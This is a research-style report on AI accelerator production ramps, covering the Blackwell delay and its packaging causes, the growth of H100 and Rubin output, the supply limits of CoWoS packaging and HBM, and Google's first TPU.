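On August 28, Nvidia confirmed that it had changed the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. It scheduled the ramp for the fourth fiscal quarter, starting October 28, and expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue that quarter. Huang said the mask change was complete and that the chip had needed no functional changes, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia's Blackwell fix to bust out billions in Q4*.

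Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in November that the company had shipped 13,000 sample GPUs in the third quarter, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). She also said Blackwell was in full production, but Nvidia said in written commentary the same day that production shipments were "scheduled to begin" in the fourth quarter. TechTarget dates Blackwell's release to early December.

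### Two dies on a flexible base

According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, Blackwell uses a higher-performing version of the TSMC process used for the H100. Each Blackwell die has 104 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100. The larger change was in the package, which joins two of these dies and has to carry 10 terabytes per second between them.

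Earlier Nvidia accelerators used CoWoS-S, which has a single sheet of silicon. Silicon is brittle, and very thin sheets become harder to handle as they get larger. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, puts the practical size limit at about 3.5 times the area of a maximum-size die. CoWoS-L avoids this limit by embedding its bridges in a layer of plastic-like organic material. Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L.

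Organic materials expand more than silicon when they heat up. If the two expansion rates differed by ten parts per million per degree Celsius, for example, heating a package 50 millimeters wide by 100 degrees would produce a mismatch of 50 micrometers, which is large for connections only tens of micrometers apart. The materials are bonded together, so the mismatch bends the package. Patel and colleagues named this warping as one of the problems with CoWoS-L. They added that the bridges between the two logic dies need very accurate placement.

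They also passed on two rumors about the repair, that the bridges needed a redesign and that Nvidia was redesigning the top few wiring layers of the Blackwell die and its bumps, the tiny solder contacts that connect the die to the package. A different bump layout could plausibly reduce the stress or tolerate more misalignment.

Taiwanese newspapers gave a somewhat different account. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Blackwell Overcomes Delays, as GB200 Reportedly Sets for December Mass Production* relayed a report that the metal layers had been unstable, engineers had solved the problem by July, and Nvidia had changed six mask layers without a new tape-out. That change still counts as a respin because the masks changed after first silicon.

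The figure of six may be unreliable, because the same article predicted CoWoS-S packaging for that year's GB200s, which is hard to reconcile with a package built around CoWoS-L bridges. Huang later said that Blackwell would largely use CoWoS-L, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*.

In these 2024 statements, Nvidia confirmed a low yield, a change to the GPU mask and a later improvement in yield. Analysts and unnamed sources reported the warping, the faulty bridges and the number of changed layers. The accounts agree that the repair was in the wiring, which fits Huang's statement that the chip's functions stayed the same.

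### Nvidia's design or TSMC's packaging

In August 2024 outsiders disagreed about who was to blame for the delay. The Information's sources described a design flaw. The Taiwanese Economic Daily News, cited by TrendForce, said the problem was probably the yield of TSMC's advanced packaging. Patel and colleagues blamed both Nvidia and TSMC but called Nvidia's design the core issue. They noted that the companies had planned a very aggressive ramp, to more than a million chips a quarter, with a packaging method that nobody had used at high volume.

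The confirmed repair suggests that the fault was mainly Nvidia's, because TSMC does not design Nvidia's dies and the yield improved after a change to the die's masks. But a die can be sound by itself and still be a poor match for its package, in which case the distinction between a design fault and a packaging fault means little. Fierce Sensors assumed that both companies had worked on the change.

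Packaging capacity was a separate problem. TSMC had built many CoWoS-S lines and had to convert some of them to CoWoS-L while building a new factory. According to Patel and colleagues, this would make output uneven and leave Nvidia short of Blackwell chips even without the fault.

### How long the delay was

Estimates of the delay range from weeks to half a year, partly because people measured different things.

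CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues* reported SemiAnalysis's revised dates, which moved the first Blackwell GPU from the third to the fourth quarter of 2024 and the GB200 from the fourth quarter to the first quarter of 2025. At the optimistic end, Matt Ramsay of the investment bank TD Cowen wrote of possible "weekslong" delays (Wu and King, 2024, *Nvidia chip delays risk eroding its AI edge*). Comparing Huang's May schedule with Nvidia's later statements gives the longest estimate of the delay.

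| Basis | Original date | Later date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsay, analyst | Not given | Not given | Weeks |
| The Information, unnamed sources | Not given | Big shipments in early 2025 | 3 months or more |
| SemiAnalysis, first Blackwell GPU | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | About 3 months |
| SemiAnalysis, GB200 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | About 3 months |
| Huang's May schedule | Fiscal quarter ending July 28, 2024 | Fiscal quarter starting October 28, 2024 | About 6 months |

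The six-month figure is probably too high. It depends on Huang having meant production shipments in May, but he may have been counting samples, which did go out on time. Three months is the best estimate for first shipments. The SemiAnalysis and Information reports may share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were fully independent.

If engineers had the solution in July and the revised B200 was due in late October, as TrendForce reported, the repair took about 12 to 17 weeks. That is about right for a metal-layer respin but much too short for a full respin at normal speed.

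Patel and colleagues expected the fault to reduce the volume of Blackwell more than it delayed the first units, so the date of first shipment also understates the fault's effect. They thought Nvidia would give most of its limited supply to the GB200 and make only small numbers of the B100 and B200 for ordinary eight-GPU servers. They reported that Nvidia was planning to fill the gap with the B200A, a smaller, single-die accelerator that could use the older CoWoS-S packaging. An air-cooled rack for the B200A was supposed to ship within six months of the start of its design.

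Hopper made up for much of the shortfall. Nvidia's data center revenue rose from $26.3 billion in the second quarter to $30.8 billion in the third, while Blackwell was still available only as samples. Customers waiting for Blackwell could often buy H200s instead, so the supply of computing power was interrupted for less time than Blackwell was delayed, if at all.

Nvidia's write-downs of low-yielding Blackwell material presumably came to somewhat less than $1 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 78.4 to 75.1 percent in the second quarter. The company attributed the fall primarily to these write-downs and a larger share of new products. A drop of 3.3 percentage points on $30.0 billion of revenue is about $1 billion.

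### The revenue ramp

Blackwell brought in $11.0 billion in its first quarter of production sales, which ended on January 26, 2025. Nvidia had forecast "several billion dollars" the previous August. Kress said sales exceeded the company's expectations (MarketBeat, *NVIDIA Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*) and called Blackwell's ramp the fastest of any product in Nvidia's history (Constellation Research, *Nvidia strong Q4, outlook eases AI infrastructure spending fears for now*).

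Blackwell made up about 31 percent of the $35.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Data center revenue grew by $4.8 billion from the previous quarter. Data center revenue from other products therefore fell by about $6 billion, so more than half of Blackwell's sales replaced sales of those products.

The speed of this ramp is a little misleading because Nvidia had months to accumulate parts. Sales of $11.0 billion average about $850 million a week over 13 weeks, or closer to $1.4 billion a week if they started only in early December. A production line that had just started could not deliver so much at once. At the company-wide margin Nvidia forecast for the quarter, these products would have cost about $3 billion to make. Nvidia held $7.7 billion of inventory on October 27, the day before the quarter began.

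Chips sold between October 28, 2024 and January 26, 2025 would normally have started as wafers about 27 weeks earlier, between late April and late July 2024, so many of them would have entered the factory before the fix was ready. This fits a metal-layer respin, since unfinished wafers could still receive the new wiring. Some of the chips sold may also have been working chips made with the old masks, or the factory may have given new wafers priority.

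For the following year, Nvidia's total data center revenue sets an upper limit on Blackwell sales. It includes Hopper and networking equipment, so Blackwell's own revenue was lower. Nvidia reported $193.7 billion for fiscal 2026 and $62.3 billion for its last quarter, which was 22 percent more than the quarter before. Those figures imply the others:

| Fiscal period | Ended | Total data center revenue |
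|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | January 26, 2025 | $35.6 billion, including $11.0 billion from Blackwell |
| Q1 and Q2 2026 | July 27, 2025 | About $80 billion over two quarters (calculated) |
| Q3 2026 | October 26, 2025 | About $51 billion (calculated) |
| Q4 2026 | January 25, 2026 | $62.3 billion |

Sales grew modestly in the first half of the year, averaging about $40 billion a quarter, and much faster in the second. Nvidia was still building up supplies in the middle of the year. S&P Global quotes executives saying inventory rose from $11 billion to $15 billion in the second quarter to support the ramp of Blackwell and its successor, Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia had warned in November 2024 that demand would exceed supply for several quarters, so limited supply probably held back sales early on.

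### Faults in the GB200 rack

The NVL72 draws about 125 kilowatts, while most data centers at the time allowed about 12 to 20 kilowatts per rack. Removing that much heat requires liquid cooling, with pipes and connectors that have to stay watertight when technicians pull out a tray.

Patel and colleagues listed several problems in August 2024: overheating, poor power delivery, water leaking from the quick-release connectors, a slow start in the supply of cooling parts, and difficulties with the complex circuit boards. They considered most of these minor and did not think they had caused the reduced volumes. Two days later, Wu and King treated problems with the rack as more important. Their sources said that problems with "supporting technology" would delay large-scale availability of Nvidia's combined processor and GPU product.

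SiliconANGLE (2024) described new reports in November that chips were still overheating when engineers tested them together in server racks. Nvidia played down the reports and kept its production schedule. The record revenue that followed does not show whether overheating delayed deployment, because Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers parts to a server maker, even if the finished rack then spends weeks in testing.

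A single failure can also stop more GPUs in a rack than in a server. If one GPU breaks in an eight-GPU H100 server, all eight have to stop. In an NVL72 without spares, one failure can put the whole rack out of service for a considerable time. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia recommended keeping at least one compute tray, which holds four GPUs, in reserve. They expected customers to reserve two, leaving 64 of the 72 GPUs at work. A buyer who reserves two trays has 11 percent fewer accelerators running than the delivery figures imply, even when nothing is broken.

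### How much each cause added

The fault in the chip and its package delayed first shipments by about three months. This is the best-supported of the three figures because it matches the revised product dates and the time a metal-layer respin takes.

The shortage of CoWoS-L capacity probably did little to delay the first shipment, since even a small packaging line can supply the first customers, but it did limit volume. Its effect on volume is hard to separate from the fault's, because low yield also wastes packaging capacity. If only 60 of every 100 accelerators a line packages work, it delivers no more than a line with 60 percent of the capacity and no failures.

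The 2024 reports don't give enough information to estimate how many weeks the rack faults added to deployment. They describe problems in testing, before most customers had large numbers of racks, so they don't show how long a delivered rack took to begin useful work. Some repairs also overlapped with the wait for chips. If engineers spent two months fixing leaks while the revised GPUs were still in the factory, those two months added nothing to the total delay. The full repair time adds to the delay only when the GPUs are finished but the racks for them are not ready, which became more likely in 2025 as chip supply improved.

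## How fast output grew for the H100 and Rubin

Nvidia's partners shipped the first H100 systems in October 2022, and sales reached roughly 100,000 chips a month about eight months later. Rubin passed 72,000 GPUs a month within four months of its first sales in August 2026. Each Rubin has several times the computing power of an H100, so the two ramps differ much more in computing power than in number of chips. Neither launch had a confirmed setback like Blackwell's, so both are useful examples of how quickly output can grow once a design works.

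### What limits the growth of output

A rack-scale accelerator needs logic dies, stacks of HBM, a place on the packaging line and a rack to go into. Output can't exceed what the scarcest of these allows. A Rubin GPU has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and 72 GPUs fill a rack, so monthly output has a simple upper limit:

GPUs per month = min(D/2, M/8, P, 72R)

Here D is the number of good logic dies that arrive in a month, M the number of HBM stacks, P the number of packages that pass testing, and R the number of racks that server makers can assemble.

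Suppose suppliers deliver enough dies for 100,000 GPUs, packaging for 90,000, memory for 72,000 and racks for 86,400. Nvidia can then ship 72,000 complete GPUs, and more packaging capacity would not help. If memory makers raised their output by 20 percent, Nvidia could ship 86,400, and rack assembly would then limit any further increase.

Output therefore grows as fast as the supply of whichever input is scarcest at the time. Stocks can make up for a shortage for a while. For example, a chip designer that bought memory early can ship accelerators faster than current memory production would allow. Once the stock runs out, output falls back to the suppliers' rate.

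### The H100's first year

Nvidia announced the H100 on March 22, 2022. On September 20 it said the chip was in full production and that its partners would start shipping systems in October. This "full production" statement came only weeks before customers could buy the product, unlike the later ones about Blackwell and Rubin.

Nvidia's later accounts match these dates. Hopper, the H100's generation, was in its 13th quarter from August to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Its first quarter, 12 quarters earlier, was therefore August to October 2022. Hopper still brought in about $2 billion in its 13th quarter, so an accelerator can stay on sale for at least three years after launch.

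Cloud customers waited longer. In March 2023 Nvidia said that Oracle was offering H100s in limited numbers and that Microsoft was running a preview. Amazon opened its H100 service to all customers in late July 2023, nine months after the first systems shipped.

Nvidia did not publish how many H100s it sold, but its data center revenue sets an upper limit. The table assumes a price of $25,000 per chip, near the low end of prices commonly quoted at the time.

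| Fiscal quarter | Approximate months | Data center revenue | Most H100s that revenue could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | August–October 2022 | $3.8 billion | 150,000 |
| Q4 2023 | November 2022–January 2023 | $3.6 billion | 145,000 |
| Q1 2024 | February–April 2023 | $4.3 billion | 170,000 |
| Q2 2024 | May–July 2023 | $10.3 billion | 410,000 |
| Q3 2024 | August–October 2023 | $14.5 billion | 580,000 |
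| Q4 2024 | November 2023–January 2024 | $18.4 billion | 740,000 |

Actual sales were lower, especially in the early quarters, because the revenue also included networking equipment and the previous-generation A100. Nvidia said in February 2023 that the H100, in its second quarter on sale, had already overtaken the A100 in revenue.

The research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia shipped about 300,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2023, and just under 500,000 A100s and H100s combined in the third. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported a figure of about 550,000 H100s for the whole year, which is a much lower rate.

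The newspaper's figure looks too low. At $25,000 each, 550,000 chips would have brought in about $14 billion, less than a third of the $47.5 billion in data center revenue Nvidia recorded from February 2023 to January 2024. Omdia's estimate for the second quarter may be somewhat high, because H100 sales at that level would make up nearly three-quarters of that quarter's revenue and leave little for networking and the A100. A rate of about 100,000 H100s a month by mid-2023 is plausible, but it could be wrong by a third.

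### The packaging and memory shortage of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and demand for accelerators jumped over the following months. Nvidia's data center revenue rose from $4.3 billion to $10.3 billion in one quarter.

That is surprisingly fast, since the product normally takes 27 weeks to go from wafer start to sale. At that pace, chips sold between May and July 2023 started as wafers between late October 2022 and late January 2023. Nvidia would have ordered many of those wafers before ChatGPT was released. It may have met some of the demand from stock and with priority lots.

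Logic wafers were also relatively easy to get. Sales of phones and PCs had slumped, which left TSMC with spare capacity, and Nvidia's own gaming chips used the same family of processes as the H100. Nvidia could plausibly have shifted wafer capacity from gaming chips to the H100. It could not have shifted packaging capacity in the same way, because ordinary gaming chips don't use CoWoS.

TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in September 2023 that the shortage was in CoWoS capacity, not in chips. He said TSMC could meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs and expected the shortage to last about 18 months. The 80 percent figure covers all of TSMC's CoWoS customers, so it doesn't show how many more H100s Nvidia would have sold without the shortage.

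Memory was also in short supply. The H100 used HBM3, which SK Hynix began mass-producing in June 2022 and at first supplied almost alone. In October 2023 SK Hynix said it had already sold all the HBM it would make in 2024. Liu's statement suggests that packaging limited output more than memory did, though it is hard to tell from outside which was the stricter limit in any given month.

UBS analysts estimated that the wait for an H100 fell from 8–11 months in late 2023 to 3–4 months by February 2024. New packaging capacity probably explains much of the drop. Some customers may also have ordered more than they needed during the shortage and then canceled, which would shorten the wait without increasing output.

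### How CoWoS capacity grew

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI collected year-end estimates from trade publications and analysts, measured in wafers a month (WPM):

| End of year | CoWoS capacity | Midpoint | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 WPM | 14,500 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 WPM | 37,500 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 WPM | 70,000 | 1.9 times |
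| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 WPM | 100,000 | 1.4 times |

Growth slowed in percentage terms but was nearly linear. TSMC added capacity for 32,500 wafers a month during 2025 and is expected to add another 30,000 during 2026, so monthly capacity rises by about 2,500 to 2,700 wafers each month. Extrapolating from the 2024 growth rate would have given about 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, two and a half times the estimate in the table.

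These figures are limited evidence of how fast output grew because they measure TSMC's capacity, and newly installed production lines may not run at their full rate. Epoch AI estimates the months between the figures by linear interpolation, so its monthly series can't show whether capacity grew smoothly.

Growth in wafer capacity also overstates growth in finished accelerators, because packages have become larger. About 30 H100 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, but perhaps only 10 to 15 Rubin packages do, because each has twice as many logic dies and more memory. At the end of 2023, TSMC's full capacity could have packaged about 435,000 H100s a month. The capacity expected at the end of 2026 could package 1.0 to 1.5 million Rubins a month, assuming perfect yield. The number of top-end packages TSMC could produce therefore grows only two- to threefold between those dates, while wafer capacity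 grows about sevenfold.

HBM supply grew at a similar pace to packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the global HBM market grew 4.5-fold in seven quarters, from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, though some of the increase may be due to the higher price of newer memory. The market dropped from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion in early 2025. Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual totals than in any single quarter.

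### Rubin from tape-out to 1,000 racks a month

In August 2025, analysts at Fubon, a Taiwanese brokerage, reported that Nvidia had taped out Rubin in late June. They said Nvidia was redesigning the chip to compete better with AMD and would tape it out again in September or October. Nvidia denied this and said Rubin was on schedule. On August 27 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the Rubin chips were "in fab," meaning TSMC was processing the wafers.

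Nvidia had received the first Rubin silicon by its November 2025 results, according to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*. Those chips almost certainly came from the June design, because a second tape-out in late September would have left less than eight weeks for masks, wafers and packaging, which is too short even for a priority lot. Nvidia could have changed the masks later, but no public evidence confirms this.

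Systems reached outside users in small numbers well before Nvidia began selling them. In March 2026 Huang said that Microsoft already had Rubin running in its Azure cloud, according to Grande AI Hub Digest (2026), a site that reposts news. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026), based on a visit, reported that a Rubin rack was running OpenAI's workloads in July, but in Nvidia's laboratory. The same day, Nvidia announced that CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had begun to adopt Rubin racks, according to Wallstreetcn's *英伟达发布Vera Rubin平台进展*, though "adopt" could mean anything from testing one rack to filling a building.

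That month there were also reports of manufacturing problems that could delay the new systems. Huang told reporters in Tokyo on July 15 that these claims were "not true," according to Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*. Nvidia shipped the first racks for revenue in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Huang was right that there was no long delay, but the August date doesn't rule out a delay of a few weeks, because Nvidia had only promised the systems for the second half of the year.

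On December 1, 2026, Ian Buck, head of Nvidia's data center computing business, announced that the company was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month. In *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, an article in the South Korean outlet iNews24, 박 (2026) calculated that this amounts to 72,000 GPUs a month.

| Date | Event | Months since tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Late June 2025 | Reported tape-out | 0 |
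| August 27, 2025 | Nvidia says the chips are "in fab" | 2 |
| By November 2025 | First silicon is back from the factory | 5 or less |
| January 5, 2026 | Nvidia claims "full production" | 6 |
| February 2026 | Customers receive samples | 8 |
| August 2026 | First racks ship for revenue | 13–14 |
| December 1, 2026 | Nvidia announces over 1,000 racks a month | 17 |

Rubin took about 17 months to go from tape-out to 1,000 racks a month. The tape-out date comes from brokerage analysts and could be wrong by several weeks. The end date is the latest possible one, since Nvidia may have passed that rate before Buck announced it.

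More than half of the 17 months came between first silicon and the first sale. Part of this was unavoidable, because racks sold in mid-August needed wafers started about 30 weeks earlier, in mid-January. That date fits the charitable reading of Nvidia's "full production" claim on January 5. It left about two months for bring-up after first silicon in November. Nvidia would have had to risk ordering production wafers before it finished testing the chips and before customers had samples.

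### The $20 billion forecast

In August 2026, Kress predicted that Rubin would make up about 20 percent of data center revenue in the quarter ending October 25. Tom's Hardware estimated this at just under $20 billion, assuming total revenue of $108 billion, 92 percent of it from data centers.

The result was close to the forecast. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put Rubin's revenue at $20 billion. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion, well above the $101.9 billion that analysts expected. Rubin's share was therefore about 19 percent, slightly below Kress's percentage only because Nvidia's other products sold better than planned.

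Rubin's sales added to Blackwell's rather than replacing them. Nvidia's total revenue rose from $96.2 billion to $115.8 billion in one quarter, and the $19.6 billion increase almost exactly matches Rubin's revenue. When Blackwell launched, more than half of its first-quarter sales replaced sales of older products. Nvidia apparently had enough packaging and memory in 2026 to start a new generation without cutting production of the old one.

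The revenue is harder to reconcile with the number of racks. If Nvidia shipped 1,000 racks a month from August to October, $20 billion would be $6.7 million per rack, but analysts commonly put the price of a Blackwell rack at around $3 million. If shipments instead grew steadily from zero in early August to 1,000 a month at the end of October, Nvidia would have shipped about 1,500 racks, at more than $13 million each.

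Nvidia does not appear to have raised its prices that much. More likely, it sold many Rubin parts to server makers that had not yet built them into racks by the end of October. Nvidia's figure may also include networking equipment and processors sold separately, and "over 1,000" could mean considerably more than 1,000. Because revenue can come weeks or months before working racks, the $20 billion is not a reliable measure of how much computing power customers had received.

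### Which input limited Rubin

At 1,000 racks a month, Rubin needs only a small part of the world's capacity for logic and packaging:

| Input | Needed each month | Total available |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometer logic wafers | 3,600, at 40 good dies each | About 133,000 at TSMC in late 2025 |
| CoWoS wafers | 4,800–7,200, at 10–15 packages each | 90,000–110,000 expected at the end of 2026 |
| HBM4 stacks | 576,000 | No good public figure |
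| Rack assembly | 1,000 racks | No good public figure |

The logic total comes from Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. The wafer requirements leave out the rack's processors, switches and network chips. On these figures, Rubin would use about 3 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output and 4 to 8 percent of its packaging capacity. A general shortage of packaging would not have limited Rubin to 1,000 racks, because Nvidia could have moved capacity from Blackwell.

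The limit was more likely something that Rubin needed and Blackwell did not. It may have been 3-nanometer wafers, which SemiAnalysis named among the biggest constraints on AI computing in 2026. Blackwell's dies come from TSMC's older 5-nanometer family, so Nvidia could not have relieved a shortage of 3-nanometer wafers by making fewer Blackwell chips. The limit may also have been HBM4, since Blackwell uses an earlier generation of HBM. According to 박, Samsung said with its first-quarter results that it had begun volume sales of HBM4 for Rubin. SK Hynix also supplies it, so Rubin had at least two sources of its newest memory from early in its ramp, while the H100 had depended on one.

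Assembly and testing of the new racks could also have limited how fast output grew. Nvidia may have chosen to keep making Blackwell, which was selling well, and to increase Rubin output slowly. Public sources don't show which of these mattered most.

Nvidia's statements about rack capacity varied widely during the year. In March, Huang said the supply chain could make "thousands per week," according to Grande AI Hub Digest. In July, *NVIDIA Aiming To Produce Up To 1000 Vera Racks Per Day* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported a goal of 1,000 racks a day. It is not entirely clear whether that goal referred to Rubin racks or to racks that contain only Nvidia's Vera processors.

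If the goal meant Rubin racks, it was far out of reach in 2026. A thousand racks a day is about 30,000 a month, or 2.2 million GPUs. That exceeds the 1.0 to 1.5 million packages a month that TSMC could produce at the end of the year if it made only Rubin. Even 2,000 racks a week would need about half of all CoWoS capacity. The rate Buck announced in December was about one-ninth of that.

Foxconn plans to build nearly 500 Rubin racks a month at its Houston campus and install them there in prefabricated data center containers, according to *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy* (Takahashi, 2026). The site would add as much as half of the December rate if it gets enough chips.

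### Was this Nvidia's fastest ramp?

Kress had predicted that Rubin would have the fastest product ramp in Nvidia's history. After the November results, Kerravala (2026) wrote in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that it had. This is correct in dollars, since Rubin's first-quarter revenue was 1.8 times Blackwell's $11.0 billion.

But Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue also tripled between the Blackwell and Rubin launches, from $35.6 billion to $107.6 billion. Blackwell made up 31 percent of that revenue in its first quarter of sales and Rubin made up 19 percent, so Blackwell ramped faster as a share of sales. This comparison slightly favors Blackwell, because its delay gave Nvidia extra months to accumulate parts before that first quarter.

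Larger orders explain part of Rubin's speed. In November 2025, Nvidia executives said they had "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips over the next 14 months, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). By March 2026, Huang was predicting at least $1 trillion through 2027, according to eWeek's *Everything Nvidia Just Announced at GTC 2026*.

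Orders on this scale make it safer for suppliers to buy machines before the first chip works. They also let Nvidia commit to buying parts far in advance. Its memory commitments had reached $160 billion by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Shilov reported that its total commitments to suppliers and customers were $540 billion in November. That is more than four times its revenue for the quarter. In 2022 neither Nvidia nor its suppliers had any reason to prepare for demand like this, so they had to build much of the capacity after it came.

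Rubin also kept much of Blackwell's system design. Nvidia calls Rubin the third generation of its rack-scale systems and says it has a "proven" design and hundreds of supply partners, including 150 in Taiwan. The rack still holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and each GPU still joins two large dies with CoWoS-L packaging. Server makers already knew how to build this kind of liquid-cooled rack, and many customers had buildings with suitable cooling pipes and power supply.

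Rubin's chips were mostly new. They moved to a 3-nanometer process and to HBM4, and Nvidia redesigned the processor, switch and network chips at the same time. Blackwell had made a modest change of process but introduced a new packaging method and an unfamiliar rack. Its known problems were mostly in the package and the rack, which Rubin then reused. That reuse plausibly helped, though two launches are too few to tell how much time it saved.

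Nvidia removed the internal cables from the rack's compute trays to speed up assembly. Huang said this cut installation from two days to two hours, according to Grande AI Hub Digest. If that is accurate, the change saves only about two days in a process that lasts more than a year, but it could let each assembly line finish more racks per week.

### What happened in one month

Nvidia also says Rubin took only one month to reach customers, but accounts differ about what the month measures. According to 박, it ran from the first production rack to the first delivery to customers. Kerravala describes the period after delivery, writing that the large cloud companies brought Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took. Both accounts may come from the same statement.

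On either reading, the month covers a small part of the process. It starts with a finished rack, so it leaves out the half a year or so that the chips spent in fabrication and packaging, and the design work and bring-up before that. It also covers only the first racks, and a cloud company that has one running after a month may need much longer to install the next thousand, especially if its building is not ready.

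Nvidia and its customers had also done much of the preparation before the month started. Microsoft had a Rubin system in March, and engineers were running OpenAI's software on a rack in July. They could find and fix many problems on those early machines. If Nvidia measured both generations the same way, the halving from Blackwell still suggests that customers had learned how to bring this kind of rack into service, so a first-time buyer would probably need more than a month.

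### Comparing the two ramps

The best way to compare the H100 and Rubin is to look at monthly output at the same distance from the first shipment:

| Time since first systems shipped | H100s a month | Rubin GPUs a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 months | Fewer than 48,000 | 72,000 or more |
| 6–9 months | About 100,000 | Not yet reached |
| 9–12 months | Up to about 165,000, including A100s | Not yet reached |

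The first H100 figure is the revenue limit for November 2022 to January 2023, divided by three to get a monthly average. The other two are Omdia's estimates. The true first figure was probably less than half the limit, because much of the revenue came from the A100 and networking. Rubin's output was therefore at least 1.5 times the H100's at the same stage, and probably more than three times. Each Rubin has two large logic dies to the H100's one, so the ratio is twice as large when measured in silicon.

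Converting a number of chips into computing power requires choosing a number format, because AI chips can do more calculations per second when each number has fewer bits. Manufacturers tend to advertise the highest figure. The Decoder reported that a group of 1,152 Rubin GPUs delivers 60 exaflops, or 60 billion billion operations per second, which is about 52 petaflops per GPU with four-bit numbers. The H100 can't calculate with four-bit numbers, and its highest rate is about 2 petaflops with eight-bit numbers.

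Dividing Rubin's four-bit speed by the H100's eight-bit speed gives a ratio of 26, which exaggerates the difference. Chips normally run at most half as fast at eight bits as at four, so Rubin would reach at most 26 petaflops at eight bits, or 13 times the H100's rate.

A lower estimate comes from Nvidia's claim that Rubin can train large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. A Blackwell GPU is faster than an H100, so a Rubin would be worth more than four H100s on this task. Nvidia presumably chose a task that suits Rubin, so four is a reasonable low estimate for general use.

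Independent tests confirm that Rubin is faster but don't give a single figure for the speedup. In the December 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times AI model training, Rubin racks set the record on six of seven tests with the same number of GPUs as their predecessor, according to *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks* (Rojas, 2026).

If one Rubin GPU has the computing power of 4 to 13 H100s, the 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month that Nvidia has announced are equivalent to about 290,000 to 940,000 H100s a month. That is at least 6 times the H100's output three to four months after its first shipment, and 3 to 9 times its output in mid-2023. By Omdia's estimates, Nvidia didn't reach a million H100 sales until about the end of 2023, more than a year after the first H100 systems shipped. At the December 2026 rate, it would ship as much computing power in Rubin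 racks in one to three and a half months.

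## Timelines of accelerators from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and AMD

Nvidia sells its accelerators to many customers, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design theirs largely for their own data centers. A company that uses its own chips doesn't have to send samples to outside customers, negotiate sales or support other people's software. It still has to wait for masks, wafers and packaging, so it can save time only during design and in the months after the first chips come back from the factory.

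The public dates suggest that companies deploy chips faster when they design them for their own use, but probably by only a few months. A designer's first chip is not always slow to reach deployment. Companies seem to lose the most time on whatever they are building for the first time, which may be the chip, the rack or the software.

### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centers to run speech recognition on ordinary processors. It started an urgent project to build a chip for inference (running a trained model), called the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and bought GPUs for training. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, verified, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months. The chip entered Google's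 data centers in 2015.

That is very fast, since Rubin took 13 to 14 months just to get from tape-out to first sale. But the first TPU was much simpler. Its die was at most about 330 square millimeters, half the size of an Intel server processor of the time. It used a 28-nanometer process, which needs far fewer layers than a modern one, and drew about 40 watts when busy. It used DDR3 memory instead of HBM, so Google did not need CoWoS packaging.

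Google's engineers also gave up performance to save time. They put the TPU on a card that fits a disk slot in existing servers, so Google did not have to design new racks or cooling. The server's own processor sent the TPU its instructions, which made the hardware easier to design and debug. The team left out circuits for skipping multiplications by zero. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that faster memory, which they could have added with more time, would have made the chip two to three times as fast.

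Being its own customer helped Google most with software. Six applications made up 95 percent of the TPU's work, and each took only 100 to 1,500 lines of code. Google could deploy the chip once those applications ran, and its engineers spent the first 18 months of deployment improving the software that assigns data to on-chip memory.

Jouppi (2016), in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, wrote that the team had applications running at speed in Google's data centers within 22 days of the first tested silicon. This is probably the best public figure for how quickly a company can put its own working chip into service. The 22 days exclude fabrication, and Jouppi did not say how many chips were running by then.

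### Later chips from Google and Amazon

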